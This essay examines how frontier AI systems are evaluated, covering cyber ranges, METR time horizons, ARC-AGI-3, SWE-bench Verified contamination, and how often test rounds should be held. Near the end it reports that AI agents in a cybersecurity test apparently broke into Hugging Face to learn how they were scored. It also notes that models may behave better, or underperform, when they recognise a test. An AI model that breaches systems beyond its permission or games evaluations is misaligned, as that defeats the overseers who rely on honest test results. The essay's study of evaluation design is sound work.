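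## Recurring evaluations of frontier AI: what the contests imply for them

A frontier AI evaluation tests what the most capable current AI systems can do or tend to do. Companies and governments use the results to decide whether to release a system and what precautions it needs, so a mistaken belief can do more harm here than in film recommendation.

Most of these tests follow the release of new models rather than a fixed schedule. The *Results* scoreboard of ARC Prize, a foundation that sets puzzles for AI systems, has six entries dated between 5 and 20 November 2026, for models from four companies.

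### How outsiders test frontier AI in late 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that an AI system tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, a small and weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

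AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the first models it tested there broke in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that the true success rate is above about 78%, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start.

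METR, the non-profit behind the time horizons that forecasters have relied on, pays skilled people to do its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve, which amounts to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. If β is 1, the model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff also check the runs for cheating and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

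By May 2026 the best models were so good that METR warned against trusting any measurement above 16 hours. It published a new version of the evaluation in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of their report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and "are getting harder to ...".

AI models saturated ARC Prize's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, even faster. It consists of small games without instructions or stated goals, so players have to work out the goal themselves. When ARC Prize (2026) launched it in March, people scored 100% and frontier AI scored 0.26%. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, and the best models from Google and Anthropic had scored above 97%.

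The best models still score well below the maximum on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Cognition, a company that sells AI coding software, launched it in October 2026. In Anthropic's own comparison the next month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 49.1%.

Some assessors now work inside the companies. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These assessors study one company closely and don't rank companies against one another.

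| | When it happens | What stays hidden | Who judges | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP | Every two years, on announced dates | Measured structures, until the predictions are in | Assessors who don't compete in that part | Every group's scores |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Around model releases | Details of the network | A government institute | Success rates, times and costs for a few models |
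| METR's time horizons | After a release, if METR has capacity | Some of the tasks | METR staff | A chart with some models missing |
| ARC-AGI-3 | At model releases, plus a yearly prize contest | Two of the three sets of games | ARC Prize | Scores and costs for each model |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | October 2026 | Most of the key evidence, even after publication | METR staff | Main conclusions and a list of what is missing |

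These tests share many features with scheduled contests, but only ARC Prize's yearly contest gives rivals a common deadline. Keeping the tasks hidden matters more than it did in CASP, because an AI model is trained on much of the public internet and its training data may include the answers.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

From August 2024 most companies used SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models could program. Its 500 problems came from bug reports and feature requests that programmers had already resolved in 12 public software projects. A model received the original report and the code from before the fix, then wrote its own fix, which was checked with tests the model couldn't see. To choose the problems, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidates.

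In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible for the small gain. It asked at least six engineers to examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

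They found serious faults in 82 of these problems, or 59.4%. In 49 of them, the tests required details that the report didn't mention. One test rejected any solution that didn't include a function called "get_annotation", though a programmer could have fixed the bug without it. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one problem described a single bug in a mathematics program, but its tests covered three.

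The 82 faulty problems made up 16.4% of the set. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would have scored 83.6%, less than three points above the record. The forecasters' median prediction for the end of 2025 was 88%, a score that models could therefore hardly reach unless they had seen the answers.

Some models had already seen the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These were worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record had risen over the previous six months. For one problem, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns each. All of them could reproduce the original fix or exact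 details of the wording for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

The two faults made each other worse. On a fair test, a model that has memorized the official solution has only a modest advantage, because other models can solve the problem in their own way. When the tests accept only the official solution, memorizing it may be the only way to pass.

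OpenAI had a stake in the matter, since it was competing on the benchmark it had decided to drop. But it was criticising a set it had made itself, and it published evidence against its own model. The research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. The audit doesn't show what share of all 500 problems are faulty, because OpenAI audited only problems that a model had trouble with. It also gives little reason to doubt the early gains, which were far too large to come from a few dozen bad problems.

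### Fresh tasks and independent judges

CASP avoids this kind of contamination because groups submit their predictions before anyone publishes the structures. AI evaluators can avoid it too by writing new tasks for each round. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it but, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memorization may explain much of the difference, but the new flaws may also have been harder, as the new photographs were when researchers rebuilt ImageNet. Testing an older model, trained before either set of flaws became public, would help to separate these explanations.

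Creating new tasks takes a lot of human work. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Keeping tasks secret also makes mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't check the answer key. CASP limits this problem by keeping the answers secret only until the round is over, and AI evaluators could publish each set of tasks when they retire it.

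New tasks also make rounds harder to compare. Evaluators can address this by running an older model on each new set, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the older model does as badly as expected and the new one succeeds, its success can't be due to an easy test. This requires companies to keep old models available.

Hidden tasks make it harder for contestants to game a test, but someone still has to judge the results fairly. A rule like CASP's against judging one's own category would not be enough for AI, because companies control what outside judges can see and publish. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR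 was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, though they can't check the reasoning.

Using more than one assessor also helps. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra too, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the abilities observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI later saw the same model break into a hardened network in every completed run. Both reports can be right, since the targets differed and AISI's setup mistake had helped the model. But anyone who read only Irregular's report would have underestimated what the model could do.

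Assessors also need money that contestants can't withdraw. After CASP's US grant lapsed, the contest accepted a gift from Google DeepMind, a past contestant. METR states that AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage. Usage need not be expensive. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 come to about $2,000, which must be far less than AISI spent on five months of building. A modest public budget could cover both the runs and the building. Public money has its own risks, because governments cut budgets and may want their country's companies to do well. No budget, public or private, can buy access to a model that a company refuses to share.

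### Scores, failures and forecasts

The Netflix Prize showed the risk of relying on a single score, since contestants spent three years reducing an error that mattered less and less to the company. In frontier AI evaluations, a second score can also keep a test useful for longer. Both Astra models broke into AISI's network every time, so they had the same success rate, but they differed in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for its successor.

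A single score can also hide how much the result depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With software that preserved the model's internal reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% and cost less. The first score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but the second is needed to judge what the model is capable of.

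With ten scores, every company can advertise the one it won, though organisers can limit this by announcing beforehand which score counts most. Freiesleben and Zezulka also point to a check from psychology that requires several scores: tests of the same ability should agree with one another, and tests of different abilities should not agree too closely.

Failures deserve as much publicity as successes. If readers see mainly successes, even careful readers will become too confident, as the work on publication bias showed. ARC Prize sets a good example. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz notes that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the new ARC-AGI-3 games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff downloaded the records of every public game the two models had played, including the models' reasoning, and described how they went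 wrong.

Developers can train on a published list of failures, which may raise the next score without improving the ability being tested. That is a good reason to change the tasks after publishing the failures, rather than keep the failures secret.

Forecasts take less work than any of this, and the four contests had almost none. After the Zero Energy results, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." This is good evidence of surprise, but he wrote it after learning the result. If AISI's staff had each recorded a probability for that result in October, everyone could see how large the surprise was and who had expected it.

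One forecaster did make a numerical forecast of METR's measurements. The post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. METR then estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released early that year, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Because the range was on record, the forecaster could see that progress was faster than it implied and say so publicly.

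Organisers should also ask forecasters what each possible result would mean. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) compares METR's chart to a Rorschach test, because optimists take it as a sign that human-level AI is close and worriers as a sign of catastrophe. Jitendra Malik's conversation with Geoffrey Hinton suggests that people find it harder to explain a result away if they said beforehand that it would change their minds. However, organisers may start designing tests to produce surprises, which would be harder if outsiders chose the forecasting questions.

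### Checking the results in real use

Success on a test can differ greatly from success at work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor quality or broken project conventions. That finding is a good argument for judging changes as FrontierCode does, by whether a maintainer would accept them.

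Naam (2026) thinks the difference is much larger for research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the length of tasks that models complete inside AI companies with estimates extended from METR's chart. At 80% success, the chart-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If task length doubles every four months, a factor of 33 is about 20 months of progress.

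The exact factor is doubtful, since Naam had to infer the METR figures from a different index of ability, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But METR itself expects a difference, because its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

Follow-up studies are slow, and AI companies own most of the data. By the time a study finishes, the model it covers may be two generations old, but the study can still show how much test scores typically overstate usefulness, and readers can apply that estimate to the next model. After DARPA's races, it took years of road testing to learn what the results implied for driverless taxis, and nobody had planned that testing as part of the contest. AI evaluators could plan follow-up studies from the start, for example by checking a sample of each round's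 tasks against real work six months later.

### How far apart should the rounds be?

If an ability doubles every d months and the rounds are T months apart, then between rounds it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

Newsroom America's report of November 2026 gives four months as the doubling time on METR's chart. At that rate, the length of task that models can complete would grow eightfold between yearly rounds and 64-fold between rounds two years apart, as CASP's are.

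The doubling time is only slightly uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR estimates the time people need for tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A change of that size would keep a four-month estimate above 3.6 months. METR's first estimate, based on models released since 2019, was seven months.

| Months between rounds | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
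|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 10 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 | 102 times | 64 times | 11 times |

Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the formula is more reliable for the long tasks that now matter.

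The horizons are less certain than their growth. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of progress. Rounds only a month or two apart could still show which model was ahead, but they would add little to what the previous round had shown about absolute ability.

Organisers also have to build a test that will still be hard enough when they use it. If building takes b months and the test must last until the next round, it should include tasks longer than today's best models can manage by a factor of

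2^((b + T)/d)

With AISI's five months of building and yearly rounds, that is 2^(17/4), or about 19 times. With rounds every six months, it is about seven times. AISI doesn't measure hacking by task length, so these numbers are only a guide for its ranges, but they may help explain why a test that took five months to build could be beaten as soon as it was used.

METR's experience is consistent with this calculation. It added Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026 and, after correcting a mistake in its analysis in March, put the model's horizon at about 12 hours. Its tasks could measure horizons only up to 16 hours, a level that a 12-hour horizon doubling every four months would reach in about seven weeks. In early April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart "might be obsolete soon". METR added its own warning about long tasks on 8 May, 11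 weeks after it published its first figure for Opus 4.6.

An interval of about six months seems the best compromise. Abilities would roughly triple between rounds, a large change but one that a well-designed test could cover. Three-month rounds would leave too little time to write good tasks unless several teams worked in rotation. If the doubling time returned to seven months, yearly rounds would work almost as well.

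### Fixed dates or model releases?

The strongest reason to test models at each release, rather than in fixed rounds, is that the result arrives when somebody has to act on it. If rounds were held every six months, a model released at a random time would wait three months on average for its test, and a dangerous one could do a great deal of harm in that time. Even testing at release can be too late for safety decisions, because a company's staff may use a model for months beforehand. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation, which checks for harmful tendencies, before anyone in the company may use a new model.

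Results tied to releases are less useful for following the whole field, because reports on single models at different times make it hard to tell who is ahead or how fast the field is moving. METR tests what it has time for, and in spring 2026 the recent models it listed as unmeasured included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models, though it expects to test others. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published a joint report on the hacking abilities of one other model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026).

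If evaluations were held on fixed dates, every company would face the same fresh tasks in the same week, so none could benefit from a test that had been circulating for months, and forecasters would know exactly what they were forecasting. But companies might release a model just after a round to avoid it, or rush one to be ready in time. Requiring each company to enter the strongest model it was using internally on the date would remove much of the incentive to do either. The embedded assessors could check that each company had complied.

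There is little reason to choose between testing on fixed dates and testing at set points in a model's development. Tests for dangerous abilities should come before internal use and again before release, whatever the date. A shared round twice a year could then compare all the companies and show whether the private tests had missed something.

### Where the comparison with the contests fails

In the four contests, only the people could cheat, but an AI agent with access to a computer can itself look for the answer key. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently in part to learn how the test was scored. Evaluators must therefore hide the answers from the system as well as from the company behind it. Even with the answers hidden, a system that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would elsewhere,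 or show less ability than it has.

Frontier AI evaluations are also harder to make public. CASP publishes its targets, the predictions and the methods behind them, and much of its effect on beliefs came from everyone seeing the same evidence. An evaluator who published exactly how a model broke into a well-defended network would help criminals. AISI can publish success rates and a description of the test, and share the rest with the security agencies. This is probably enough to persuade people who trust AISI, but sceptics have to take more on trust than protein researchers did in 2020, when dozens of laboratories had measured the structures themselves.

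CASP contestants who withheld their best method lost, but an AI company may gain by keeping its strongest model private, since it can use the model to speed up its own research. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its safety rules. That level includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Outsiders learned of this possibility because OpenAI chose to announce it. A public ranking shows only the minimum that companies' models can do. If a company's private model is six months ahead, the formula above puts its time horizon at nearly three times the published one.

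The largest difference is in the question. A contest looks for the best entry, and one success is enough to prove that something is possible. Safety depends on the worst thing a system might do in all its uses. If it does something harmful with probability p each time, the chance of at least one harmful act in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a failure, but it should fail about 100 times in a million uses. Safety tests need a fixed standard rather than a ranking, because the safest of five systems may still be too dangerous to release.

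Poor results are also ambiguous in a way they were not at CASP, where every team wanted to do well. A low score for a dangerous ability may mean that the model lacks it or that the testers didn't bring it out. ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, show how much a score can depend on the way a model is tested. Evaluators looking for an upper limit should try several kinds of supporting software and report the best result, though even that is only a lower bound on what a determined attacker might achieve.

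### Do public contests speed up risky abilities?

Organisers of such contests credit them with speeding up progress. ARC Prize (2025) said its contest had "catalyzed" several freely available methods in which a system repeatedly refines its answer, and expected these to push AI reasoning further in 2026. The history of CASP supports the worry that contests could speed up harmful work too. A clear public score helped attract DeepMind to protein structure, and would presumably attract able people to a harmful goal as well.

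Still, prizes probably have little effect on the strongest models. ARC Prize offered $2 million for its 2026 contests, while large AI companies spend billions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model that nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 also scored 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics test FrontierMath. Its success on ARC-AGI-3 therefore probably came from general improvement rather than from work on the games. The contest may do more for people outside those companies. ARC Prize's account of an early round of the 2026 contest explains how the second-placed entry worked, using a freely available Google model small enough to run locally.

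Public results help defenders as well. After AISI's report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. Those organisations would have had less reason to listen if OpenAI had kept the evidence private.

Public contests seem most dangerous for narrow harmful skills that few people are working on and nobody yet measures publicly. A prize and leaderboard for designing pathogens, for example, would give a scattered group of people a common goal and show them which methods work. Governments should test such skills privately and without prizes. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve general abilities like programming, so an extra public contest there adds little risk and gives everyone else a better idea of what AI will soon be able to do.

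### Proposals for a calendar

ARC Prize has come closest to planning regular rounds. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had begun work on a fourth version and planned a fifth. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that ARC Prize intends to release one version a year if progress warrants it, but hasn't committed to fixed dates. Given what happened to the third version, a year between versions may be too long. METR labels its November report an update for the fourth quarter of 2026, so it may be starting a quarterly series.

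Regli and colleagues want computer scientists to agree on new grand challenges that come with a way to measure progress. Most of the Computing Research Association's five challenges of 2002 had no such measure. They suggest criteria for choosing challenges but no dates for testing them.

Evaluators could also use contests that already run on a schedule, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Organisers of hacking contests for people also set fresh tasks throughout the year, and in 2025 GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the hardest of these, among some of the best teams in the world. The organisers already write the tasks, have no stake in which AI company wins, and announce the date months ahead. Evaluators would only need companies to agree to report every entry, and someone to collect the forecasts.
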